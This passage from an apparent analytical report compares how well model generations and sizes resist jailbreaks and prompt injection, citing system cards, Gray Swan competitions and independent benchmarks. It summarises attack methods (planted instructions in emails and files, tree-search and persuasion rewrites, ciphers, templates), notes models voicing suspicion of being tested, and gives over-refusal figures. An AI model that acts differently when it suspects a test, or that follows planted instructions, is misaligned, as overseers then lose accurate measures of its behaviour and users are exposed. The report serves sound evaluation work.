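The size gain does not isolate the effect of size, because the two older models come from different generations. Haiku 3.5 dates from late 2024 and Sonnet 4 from May 2025, so the larger model scored lower despite about half a year of newer training. The split that uses Sonnet 4.5 avoids this problem. It gives a generation gain of 5.4 points among large models and a size gain of 2.6 points within the new generation, and the difference is again 2.8 points. On that reading, the larger model was more robust, but the new training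 more than made up for the smaller size.

These numbers may not support either reading, because Anthropic gave no error margins or attempt counts for its injection tests. At these success rates, a 2.8-point lead would need about 700 independent attempts per model to exceed a 95% margin of error, and a one-point difference would need more than 6,000.

The second injection test used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside services. Anthropic planted instructions in simulated email, Slack messages and shared documents. Haiku 4.5 resisted 92.5% of attacks, again ahead of Sonnet 4 at 91.1%, but Haiku 3.5 did best at 95.5%. The formula gives 1.4 = −3.0 − (−4.4), because Haiku 4.5 scored 3.0 points below Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 scored 4.4 points below it. Since Haiku 4.5 did worse than its own predecessor, its lead over Sonnet 4 is not evidence of better training.

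Anthropic reported in its 2024 model card, which Willison quotes, that it had trained Haiku 3.5 specifically on adversarial interactions to help it resist prompt injection. This training makes the model's score less surprising. The comparison is therefore between two versions of injection training, and the later version was not better on every kind of attack.

In the third test, the models operated a virtual computer by clicking and typing, and could run into hidden instructions on websites or in files. Haiku 4.5, the newer small model, resisted 72.2% of attacks, fewer than the 74.3% resisted by the older and larger Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 resisted 78.0%. Haiku 3.5 could not operate a computer, so the 2.1-point gap between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 can be split into generation and size only by comparing both with Sonnet 4.5. The generation gain from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was 3.7 points, and the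 size gain from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 was 5.8 points.

With classifiers switched on, Haiku 4.5's computer-use score rose to 92.4%, well above the 82.6% that both Sonnet models reached. The combined score is a poor measure of Haiku's own resistance because it includes attacks that the classifiers stopped. Without classifiers, Haiku 4.5 let through more attacks than either Sonnet. The classifiers stopped about 73% of the attacks that got past Haiku 4.5, but only about 32% of those that got past Sonnet 4 and 21% of those that got past Sonnet 4.5. The most likely reason is that Anthropic had better classifiers by the time it tested Haiku 4.5, though they may also be better at catching the kinds of attacks that get past Haiku.

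### Haiku 4.5's suspicion of being tested

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and Haiku 4.5 often said it suspected one. Anthropic ran an automated audit in which Sonnet 4.5 played the other parties in simulated situations, some of which tempted the model to help with misuse. After Anthropic filtered out unrealistic scenarios, Haiku 4.5 showed clear signs of suspecting a test in about 9% of the 830 transcripts, somewhat more often than Sonnet 4.5 and more than three times as often as Opus 4.1. In an earlier run without the filter, Haiku 4.5's rate was more than seven times Opus 4.1's.

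This affects comparisons between generations because the newer models voiced more suspicion of being tested. If suspicion improves behaviour, some of their advantage over Opus 4.1 exists only in tests. The 9% comes from the alignment audit, not the refusal or injection tests, whose short prompts may give a model less reason for suspicion. It also counts only suspicion the model voiced.

Anthropic was less consistent about how far this weakens its results. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, called the model Anthropic's safest yet by the audit's measure, because its rate of misaligned behaviour was lower than that of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 by a statistically significant margin. In the system card, Anthropic thought Haiku 4.5 was probably slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 but was not confident enough in such fine comparisons to claim it. The system card's wording seems safer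 to rely on.

Later models have not always voiced more suspicion that they were being tested. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that Opus 5 voiced this suspicion less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not identify why.

### Sonnet 5 against Opus 4.8

The Opus 5 card also lets readers compare Sonnet 5, from June 2026, with Opus 4.8, an older model from the tier above. By then, Anthropic had stopped using the Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark from the Haiku 4.5 card because its models were close to perfect on it. Gray Swan built the replacement with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers, based on a public attack competition. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many different models.

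The first row below gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on that benchmark. The other rows give the share of all attempts that succeeded in tests with stronger, adaptive attackers. All the models used extended reasoning, and none had added safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
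| Adaptive attacks, coding | 7.03% | 0.31% | 0.56% | 0.45% |
| Adaptive attacks, computer use | 7.14% | 2.25% | 0.54% | 0.82% |
| Adaptive attacks, web browser | 31.5% | 0.93% | 3.70% | 29.7% |

On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sonnet 5 was 0.4 points behind the older, larger Opus 4.8. Opus 5 was 3.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 and 3.9 points ahead of Sonnet 5. Anthropic gave no margins of error, and a 0.4-point gap over 28 scenarios is best read as a tie.

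Under adaptive attack, Sonnet 5's attack success rate was about 23 times lower than Opus 4.8's in coding and 34 times lower in the browser. Size did not help in the browser test, where Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5. A specific training change made to Sonnet 5 but not Mythos 5 would explain these results better than size.

The coding result probably exaggerates Sonnet 5's lead over Opus 4.8. Gray Swan's attacker learned its attacks on 40 scenarios against an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then ran it against the newest models on the same scenarios. If the earlier set included Opus 4.8 or close relatives, the attacks fit Opus 4.8's weaknesses better than Sonnet 5's, which is the same bias as in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set for GPT-6 Astra. Without extended reasoning, attackers' success rate against Sonnet 5 in computer use rose to 6.04%,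 about the same as Opus 4.8's 6.21%, although Sonnet 5 kept its lead in coding.

Gray Swan's benchmark casts doubt on GPT-5.6 Luna's near tie with the flagship Sol in OpenAI's own injection test. Anthropic found that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against the middle model, Terra, and 43.9% against Luna. They succeeded about twice as often against Luna as against GPT-5.5, the older and larger flagship, where the rate was 20.8%. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and chose which results to publish, but the attacks came from outside both companies. The gap fits the earlier suspicion that Luna had mostly learned to resist the kinds of attack it was trained on.

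Sonnet 5 improved more against prompt injection than in multi-turn conversations. In the model's system card, Anthropic called its performance in multi-turn tests comparable to that of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, though Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier.

One test in the Opus 5 card has a score for every cell of the grid. Anthropic asked the models to carry out 112 harmful tasks on a computer, such as collecting people's data without permission, and each score is the share of tasks refused.

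| | Older models | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Sonnet 4.6: 84.8% | Sonnet 5: 84.7% |
| Large model | Opus 4.8: 81.7% | Opus 5: 93.8% |

Sonnet 5 refused 3.0 points more than Opus 4.8, but this lead did not come from the new generation, since Sonnet 4.6 had already refused 3.1 points more than Opus 4.8. The Opus models improved by 12.1 points. With 112 tasks, the margin of error on a difference between two models is roughly eight to ten points, so the Opus improvement is probably real, while Sonnet 5's lead over Opus 4.8 could be chance. The tasks were harmful requests with no jailbreak applied, so the grid measures how readily the models refuse, not how well they resist jailbreaks.

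In a similar test in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious requests, slightly more than Opus 4.8's 89.4%. But it helped with only 91.6% of permitted security tasks, while Opus 4.8 helped with 99.8%. Sonnet 5 seems to have been more cautious about security work in general.

### Haiku 5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, a year after Haiku 4.5. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the company's cheapest, fastest and most capable small model so far. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, its price per token is 90% below Haiku 4.5's. The lower price is only weak evidence that the model did not grow, because competition may have set it. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, points out that the new price exactly matches that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

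On Gray Swan's newer injection benchmark, Anthropic (2026) found that the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. A year earlier, Haiku 4.5 had been among the best of 25 model variants on Gray Swan's previous benchmark. The attacks had since become much stronger, while the model had stayed the same. A small model's lead at launch may therefore not last once attackers improve.

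Even after this large gain, Haiku 5.5 did not overtake the older large models. It scored 7.1%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5 in the July card. The newest Opus, 5.5, scored 1.0%. With Haiku 4.5 as the older small model, the formula gives 76.1 − 77.7 = −1.6. The 77.7-point gap between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 can't be attributed to size alone, because Opus 4.8 was also several months newer and had later injection training.

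Most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.2% in coding and 4.0% in tool use. Haiku 4.5 had also trailed Sonnet 4 in computer use, which suggests that small models are particularly vulnerable in this setting.

The newer small model again did much better against adaptive attacks. Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts against Haiku 5.5 in both coding and computer use. Against Haiku 4.5, it succeeded in 58% of attempts in coding and 19% in computer use. Opus 4.8's rates in July were about 7% in each. But Anthropic said that the attacker had trained against previous Claude models, so its failure against Haiku 5.5 shows that old attacks no longer transfer. Resisting an attacker trained on Haiku 5.5 itself would be harder.

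Anthropic reported Opus 5's attack success rate in computer use as 0.54% in July and 0.18% in September, or about 15 and 5 successes in 2,800 attempts. Differences of that size between Anthropic's cards may reflect a changed test or ordinary variation.

Anthropic's best example of a small model outperforming older large ones against something like a jailbreak comes from a test on elections. Simulated users try to get help with things like fabricated election claims or voice clones of officials, escalating a little with each message over several messages. In the July card, the test had 12 scenarios with ten conversations each. The grid shows the share of conversations in which a model responded appropriately throughout, first through the API with no system prompt and then on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, with the standard system prompt.

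| | Older models | Generation 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Haiku 4.5: 93%, 87% | Haiku 5.5: 99%, 98% |
| Large model | Opus 4.8: 90%, 93% | Opus 5.5: no figures |

If Anthropic ran the same test in July and October, Haiku 5.5 scored 9 points higher than Opus 4.8 through the API, without the system prompt, and 5 points higher on claude.ai, with it. The newer generation scored 6 points higher than the older one through the API and 11 points higher on claude.ai. The effect of size was inconsistent, with the larger model scoring 3 points lower than the smaller one through the API but 6 points higher on claude.ai. Opus 4.8's scores had margins of error of 3 to 4 points. Haiku 5.5 also beat Opus 5, which scored 91% in both settings.

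The result covers one topic and may not hold for others. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 improved on Haiku 4.5 in long conversations about influence operations and surveillance but got worse on weapons when tested through the API without a system prompt.

Pogorelec also gives figures for single requests on claude.ai. Haiku 5.5 gave harmless replies to 99.71% of harmful requests. It wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, while Haiku 4.5 wrongly refused 3.05%. Haiku 4.5's own card had reported a wrongful refusal rate of 0.02%. The later test used a system prompt and probably harder questions, so Haiku 5.5's 99.71% can't be compared with the 98.76% that Opus 4.1 scored in 2025.

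In Claude Code, Haiku 5.5 was both stricter and more useful than Haiku 4.5. It refused 84.3% of malicious requests, up from 66.6%, and helped with 98.9% of permitted ones, up from 88.7%. Opus 5.5 refused slightly fewer malicious requests, 81.0%, but the older Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had both refused about 89% in July. The order was the same on harmful computer tasks, where Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6%, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each refused 79.5%, and Opus 5 had refused 93.8% in July. In both tests, Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5.5 mostly because Opus 5.5 refused less than Opus 5 had.

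Some of the gain from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 may come from reasoning rather than safety training. As Willison notes, users can't switch off reasoning in Haiku 5.5, whereas Haiku 4.5 answers without extended reasoning by default. Reasoning made a large difference to Sonnet 5 in computer use.

### Newer models that did worse

Newer training doesn't seem to make models reliably more robust, even when both models are large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports mixed results. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but it gave slightly fewer harmless replies to single harmful requests, mainly about illegal drugs. In long conversations, it improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Among the models Anthropic compared as agents, it refused the fewest malicious requests and helped with the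 most permitted security tasks, so Anthropic seems to have traded some refusals for usefulness.

An independent study found a larger reversal on jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the study with the four-of-five-judges rule, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1. Fable is the public version of Mythos, the same model with stricter safeguards. Franco used two attacks on 7,826 harmful requests per model. In the first, an attacker model builds a tree of prompts, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. In the second, the attacker model rewrites each request once, without feedback, to make it more persuasive, for instance by appealing to authority.

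| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of prompts answered | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, had the highest attack success rate. The rate tripled overall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and rose eighteenfold for persuasion. Fable 5.1 did worst on requests about psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical subjects, such as ransomware, where the two Fable models resisted almost all attempts. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety, where tree search succeeded on 5.5% of requests, down from 10.2%.

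Fable 5 answered far fewer prompts, and an empty reply can't count as harmful. Among the prompts each model answered, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage on that attack came from not replying. The difference on persuasion remained after the same correction, with success rates of 3.1% against Opus 4.8, 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1.

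Safeguards outside the model may have blocked some of the prompts that went unanswered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company changed the safeguards so that they blocked fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's had at launch. Franco queried the models through a hosted service, so looser filters could account for part of the rise in the share of prompts answered, from 56.1% to 76.4%. They would not explain why Fable 5.1 was so much easier to persuade when it did answer.

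The bigger weakness of the study is that Franco attacked Fable 5.1 several months after Fable 5, using a newer attacker model. A better attacker would raise the success rate even if the target had not changed. Franco argues that it should help tree search and persuasion about equally, yet the increase was much larger for persuasion. Franco also argues that a better attacker would not have made child-safety attacks less successful. The first argument is not conclusive, because tree search gives a weak attacker several chances to correct itself, while persuasion depends on a single rewrite, so a better attacker could help persuasion more. Franco has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question.

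The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on how many of the five judges must confirm a jailbreak. If one or two are enough, Opus 4.8 is the least robust model. With one judge, its rate is 10.39%, against 9.91% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold. So the evidence that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5 is fairly strong, apart from the change of attacker, and stronger than the evidence that it is less robust than Opus 4.8.

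Fable 5.1 resisted prompt injection better than Fable 5. In Anthropic's computer-use test, attackers succeeded in 2.50% of attempts against Fable 5 and 0.07% (two of 2,800) against Fable 5.1. Franco's results suggest that Fable 5.1 is less resistant to jailbreaks, so a buyer who judged it by its injection scores could overestimate its jailbreak resistance.

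## Independent tests of several generations at once

Outside researchers sometimes test many models of different ages and sizes with the same prompts, judge and settings. This avoids the differences in method between developers' model cards and between separate studies, though a company's hosted model may still have filters that a downloaded model lacks.

### GPT-4o against newer, smaller models

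Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models in *aiXamine*, including three jailbreak tests. One uses prompt templates, one puts the request into a cipher or other notation, and one uses an adaptive attack called PAIR. All three attacks date from 2023. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model resisted. The last column gives each model's average score on four sets of harmless requests, where 100 means no over-refusal.

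| Model | Templates | Ciphers | PAIR | Jailbreak average | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.21 | 64.85 | 5 | 51.35 | 94.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.64 | 91.37 | 72 | 87.67 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.79 | 87.98 | 88 | 91.92 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.82 | 96.80 | 75 | 90.21 | 87.9 |

The smaller of OpenAI's two open models beat GPT-4o by 36 points, while the larger open model beat the smaller by only 4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size, but it was the company's flagship, so it is very likely larger than the smaller open model, which has 20.9 billion parameters. If so, the newer generation far more than made up for the smaller size. The 36 points can't be split any further with the grid formula, because neither open model is known to match GPT-4o in size.

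The 4-point gap between the open models averages three quite different results. They tied on templates, where both scored close to 100. The smaller model did 3 points better on ciphers, and the larger did 16 points better on PAIR, letting through 12% of attacks compared with 28%. Nearly all the PAIR scores in the study are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 requests per model. That would give the 16-point difference a margin of about 11 points, so the larger model's advantage is probably real. Size therefore seems to matter more against an attacker that adapts. Even on PAIR, though, the step from GPT-4o to the smaller open model was far bigger than the step between the open models, at 67 points compared with 16, or 3.89 in log-odds compared with 1.05.

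The two open models are also much closer in active parameters than their names suggest. If active parameters are what matter for refusals, this was a weak test of size.

Filters can't explain the open models' lead. Deniz and colleagues ran open models on their own machines and left the providers' filters on for hosted models such as GPT-4o, so any filtering would have helped GPT-4o. Reasoning is harder to rule out, because both open models, unlike GPT-4o, reason before they answer. The study also capped each reply at 2,048 tokens, so a model that reasons at length could run out of tokens before it answers, and an unfinished reply is unlikely to count as harmful.

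Over-refusal also accounts for some of the lead. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that come close to forbidden topics, GPT-4o scored 92.6, while gpt-oss-20b scored only 23.4 and gpt-oss-120b only 14.8. Both open models did slightly better than GPT-4o on XSTest, whose harmless questions merely sound dangerous, so they did not over-refuse in general. They seem to refuse a much wider range of requests on sensitive subjects, which would stop many jailbreaks even if the models were no better at recognizing them.

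The results for GPT-5 mini are stronger evidence in favor of the newer generation. It led GPT-4o by 39 points on jailbreaks and by 70 on PAIR, and scored only 6.5 points lower on harmless requests. Readers could easily miss this result because the study's tables call the model "GPT-5" and only an appendix identifies it as the mini version. GPT-5 mini also reasons before answering, which could explain its lead.

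*Jailbreak Foundry* tested many more attacks, 30 in all. On average, they succeeded 78.8% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, 74.5% against GPT-4o and 9.13% against gpt-oss-120b. The smaller open model was not tested. GPT-4o judged the replies in this study, whereas gpt-oss-120b was the general-purpose judge for Deniz and colleagues. gpt-oss-120b was more resistant than GPT-4o under both judges, so a judge's bias towards its own answers is unlikely to explain the difference. Deniz and colleagues also rescored their whole suite with a Google model and got nearly the same results (a correlation of 0.985).

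The choice of attacks probably exaggerates the gap. *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt 30 attacks from published papers, using GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the target model for 28 of them. Researchers mostly publish attacks that work, so GPT-4o was tested mostly on attacks already known to work against it or a close relative. Attacks developed against gpt-oss-120b would presumably have narrowed the gap, though they seem very unlikely to have closed all 65 points of it.

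Some of the newest small models now score too high for this kind of test to compare them well with larger ones. In the tests by Deniz and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 98.57 at 4 billion parameters, 99.46 at 27 billion and 99.24 at 122 billion. The 122-billion model is a mixture of experts that uses about 10 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 27-billion model does. High scores against attacks from 2023 may also reflect training on those attacks. The Qwen models scored about 40 on OR-Bench, so they too were cautious with borderline requests.

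### Weak spots behind a good average

The average ASR for gpt-oss-120b was 9.13%, and the model was safe against most of the 30 attacks. Half of them never succeeded, and only five reached a success rate of 20%. But one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51.1%, and these two account for almost half of the model's average.

The average ASR describes an attacker who picks one of the 30 methods at random. Real attackers can try several and keep the best, or read about which one works, so the relevant figure for them is the highest ASR. It was 82% for gpt-oss-120b, 94% for GPT-5.1 and 100% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which reduces the newer models' lead from huge to modest. Fewer methods work well on the newer models, whereas every method succeeded against GPT-3.5-Turbo at least half the time. Attackers therefore have to search longer for a method that works on the newer models, but they can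 still find one.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, addresses this problem by counting universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. Its five domains are chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and hacking. If AdvBench, the set of requests used in *Jailbreak Foundry*, counted as one domain, the attack that worked on 82% of requests to gpt-oss-120b would pass that threshold.

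The team assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 known techniques. They generated 1,000 by combining techniques at random, and an experienced attacker chose the combinations for the other 500. They first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. They tested those that succeeded on at least half against 24 new requests, and those that passed that round against all 72. They used the results of the random search to estimate what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak.

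| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

A model that scored zero could still have a universal jailbreak. With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about four in 1,000. The team also left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, and Franco's adaptive attacks did get some harmful replies from Fable 5. The counts for the weaker models are probably too low, because in a sample of 600 replies the automatic scoring missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures.

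The leaderboard's seven entries are all current or recent flagships, so it can't show whether a newer small model costs more to break than an older large one. This is unfortunate, because its measure suits the question better than an average ASR does. Timm and colleagues worry that someone refused by one model will seek out another that helps, and a company's cheapest or free model is an obvious place to look.

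Adding small models would still leave the cause of any difference unclear, because the team tested hosted products, including whatever filters the companies run around them. The team attributes the best results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. A small model might score well because of better training or a better deployment classifier.

### Gains among the small models

For three companies, Deniz and colleagues include the older small model, which developers' tables often leave out. Labels such as "Claude-4.5" again don't show which tier they tested. Each cell below gives the jailbreak average, then the score on harmless requests.

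| Developer | Older small model | Newer small model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 3.5: 70.5, 67.2 | Haiku 4.5: 98.5, 82.3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 49.7, 90.4 | Gemini 3 Flash: 70.3, 94.4 |
| xAI | Grok 3 mini: 47.4, 94.4 | Grok 4 Fast: 73.2, 88.3 |

All three companies' models gained between 20 and 28 points. Haiku's gain is the most informative because Anthropic's own card reports no significant difference between the two Haiku models on plain harmful requests. With jailbreaks applied, the difference is large, and the score on PAIR rose from 41 to 96. The newer Haiku's training evidently improved its handling of disguised requests in a way that a test of undisguised ones couldn't detect.

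Haiku 4.5 also refused fewer harmless requests overall. Its OR-Bench score rose from 20.3 to 80.7, although its XSTest score fell from 91.3 to 80.9. Across the study, models with higher jailbreak scores tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39 between jailbreak and harmless-request scores. A new generation can still improve on both averages, as the Haiku and Gemini pairs did. Grok 4 Fast followed the usual pattern and lost 6 points on harmless requests.

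The results for Google's models weaken the idea that each generation brings a gain. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 50.3, so version 2.5 was no improvement. The score jumped with version 3, but Nikolić's lower bound on Flash's size also roughly quadrupled between 2.5 and 3, so some of the 20.6-point gain may be due to size. Gemini 3 Flash still resisted only 20% of PAIR attacks.

A direct comparison of a newer Flash with an older Pro is hard to find. Deniz and colleagues tested no Pro models, and the only Gemini model that Timm and colleagues tested was 3.1 Pro. The closest is a side result in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on a public attack competition run by Gray Swan. The report gives the share of scenarios in which one widely reusable attack broke each of three Gemini models. The grid instead shows the share each model resisted.

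| | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | 42% | 50% |
| Pro | 55% | no figure |

In this test, the newer small model did worse than the older large one, by 50 to 55. The generation gain was 8 points (50 − 42), smaller than the size gain of 13 points (55 − 42). But the test used a single attack on at most 44 scenarios, and the margin of error on each difference is about 20 points. The result is consistent with a newer Flash being somewhat better than the older large model or much worse.

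### Size and release date across developers

In the Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, without knowing which model they faced. Each model acted as an agent with simulated tools. In some scenarios the user was the attacker and might try to get an agent working as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. In others the attacker hid text in material that the agent read, such as an event listing that told a calendar assistant to delete the year's appointments. Direct attacks by the user, which resemble jailbreaks, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for the hidden attacks, which are prompt injections.

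*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found only a limited correlation between robustness and model size, capability or amount of reasoning. Its evidence on size is thin, since most of the companies keep parameter counts secret. The plot behind the finding compares robustness with scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but there were too many exceptions for the organisers to rely on the trend. Their main example on size is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they describe as at least ten times larger than GPT-4o, without a matching difference in robustness. GPT-4.5 is also newer than GPT-4o, so the example is weak support for a benefit from newer training too.

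Results for two of OpenAI's small models suggest the opposite. According to the organisers, o3-mini and the newer o4-mini were about equally capable but had substantially different attack success rates. o4-mini was presumably the more robust, since o3-mini was among the models most vulnerable to attacks found on other models. If so, the difference came from training rather than capability. However, the comparison favours o4-mini, which was added only for the later benchmark. That benchmark reused successful attacks from the competition, none of which had been developed against o4-mini.

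The organisers also plotted ASR against release date and found little or no correlation. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies against a simple rule that newer models are safer. It is more limited as evidence about training within one company, because the models the report names came from eight developers with different priorities, and nearly all came out between early 2024 and April 2025, a short period in which to see a trend. One company could make each new model more robust while a less careful competitor's releases cancelled out the trend.

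A single attack broke between 20% and 60% of the benchmark's scenarios, depending on the model. Ten attacks broke nearly all of them for most models, so differences in rank after one attack mattered little after ten.

The same tests could show a clearer trend if organisers kept the attacks fixed over several years. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring Gray Swan competition on indirect prompt injection, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. But participants keep finding new attacks, so changes in attack success rate between rounds reflect the attackers as well as the models. Rerunning old models in each new round would separate these effects.

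Newer models also sometimes do worse than older ones in the jailbreak tests. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b three months before GPT-5.1, yet the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* succeeded about a third as often against gpt-oss-120b. The two models were vulnerable to different attacks. Attacks that present the request as code or another formal document succeeded 65.2% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 2.1% against gpt-oss-120b. *Jailbreak Foundry* suggests that a commercial assistant has to handle such documents well, which gives attackers more to exploit. If so, a model's intended use can matter more to its jailbreak resistance than its release date.

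Jailbreak resistance also changed unevenly between xAI's flagship models Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Among the expert attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found about as many or more against Grok 4.5, and the random search found more against it overall. xAI apparently fixed the biological weakness without making the model harder to jailbreak in general.

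## Studies of size within open-weight families

Meta, Alibaba and some other companies publish the weights of their models, so the parameter counts are public. They often release several sizes at about the same time, with similar training. Comparing models within such a family measures the effect of size on jailbreak resistance directly, because the generation stays roughly constant. Some researchers who made this comparison found that larger models resist jailbreaks much better, some found no difference, and a few found larger models easier to break.

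### A steep fall in two families

Pal's comparison of plain harmful requests with the same requests inside jailbreak templates shows the clearest size effect. The table covers the two families with three sizes each. Figures are percentages except in the last column, which gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between the automatic judge and a person. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A confused reply is neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance.

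| Model | ASR, plain requests | ASR, templates | Confused replies | Templates minus confused | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 | 31.1 | 39.7 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 51.2 | 12.3 | 38.9 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8 | 12.6 | 1.4 | 11.2 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0 | 65.6 | 24.7 | 40.9 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6 | 53.8 | 17.4 | 36.4 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 15.3 | 0.88 |

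In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the attack success rate of jailbreak templates fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. Sampling noise can't explain drops of this size. Larger models in Meta's Llama family also had lower attack success rates.

The larger models also complied with fewer plain requests, and the templates raised every model's log-odds of complying by a similar amount. Averaged over six models each, the rise was 2.33 among the small models and 2.00 among the large, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. When Pal assumed that the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the difference shrank from 0.33 to 0.03. So the larger models don't seem especially good at resisting the templates. They do better under attack mostly because they were already more likely to refuse plain requests.

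In *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models of under 4 billion parameters and three of 7 or 8 billion. They found that size mattered slightly for plain requests and more under jailbreaks. Pal's figures show the same pattern in percentage points. The gap between the 1B and 70B Llamas is 12.6 points on plain requests and 48.2 under jailbreak templates. In log-odds, the gap grows only from 1.7 to 2.2, so most of the apparent growth comes from the choice of scale.

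Yi and colleagues also found large differences between models of similar size, and concluded that size isn't the main factor in a small model's safety. TinyLlama-1.1B, which is built on Meta's design, complied with far more plain harmful requests than Llama-3.2-1B or MiniCPM-1B.

### Hosting and judge errors

The main flaw in Pal's study is that size and hosting changed together, since only the small models ran locally. Those local copies were compressed from the usual 16 bits per weight to 4, while the hosted services may have added filters. Pal cites earlier work in which 4-bit compression usually changed refusals only mildly, but didn't run the decisive check of testing one model both locally and through a hosted service.

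Qwen2.5-0.5B and 7B both ran locally, in 4-bit form and with the same sampling settings, so differences in setup don't affect the comparison between them. From 0.5B to 7B, a 14-fold increase in size, the attack success rate (ASR) under templates fell by 19.6 points, or 0.84 in log-odds. From 7B to 72B, a tenfold increase, it fell by 38.6 points, or 1.98 in log-odds. About 70% of the total drop in log-odds therefore came at the step where the hosting also changed. This is consistent with hosting explaining part of the effect, but size may simply matter more in that range.

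Pal also compared two models with the same hosting by accessing Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro directly through Google's service. Under templates, the attack success rate was 13.4% for Flash and 9.4% for Pro, the larger tier, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error.

The judge is also a source of error. One person re-checked about 80 of each model's replies, and their agreement with the judge fell as the ASR rose (a correlation of −0.96). If the re-checked replies were typical of the rest, a kappa of 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B means roughly one disagreement in 80 replies, and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B means about 11. The measurements are therefore least reliable for the models with the highest ASRs, and kappa doesn't show whether the judge was too harsh or too lenient on them.

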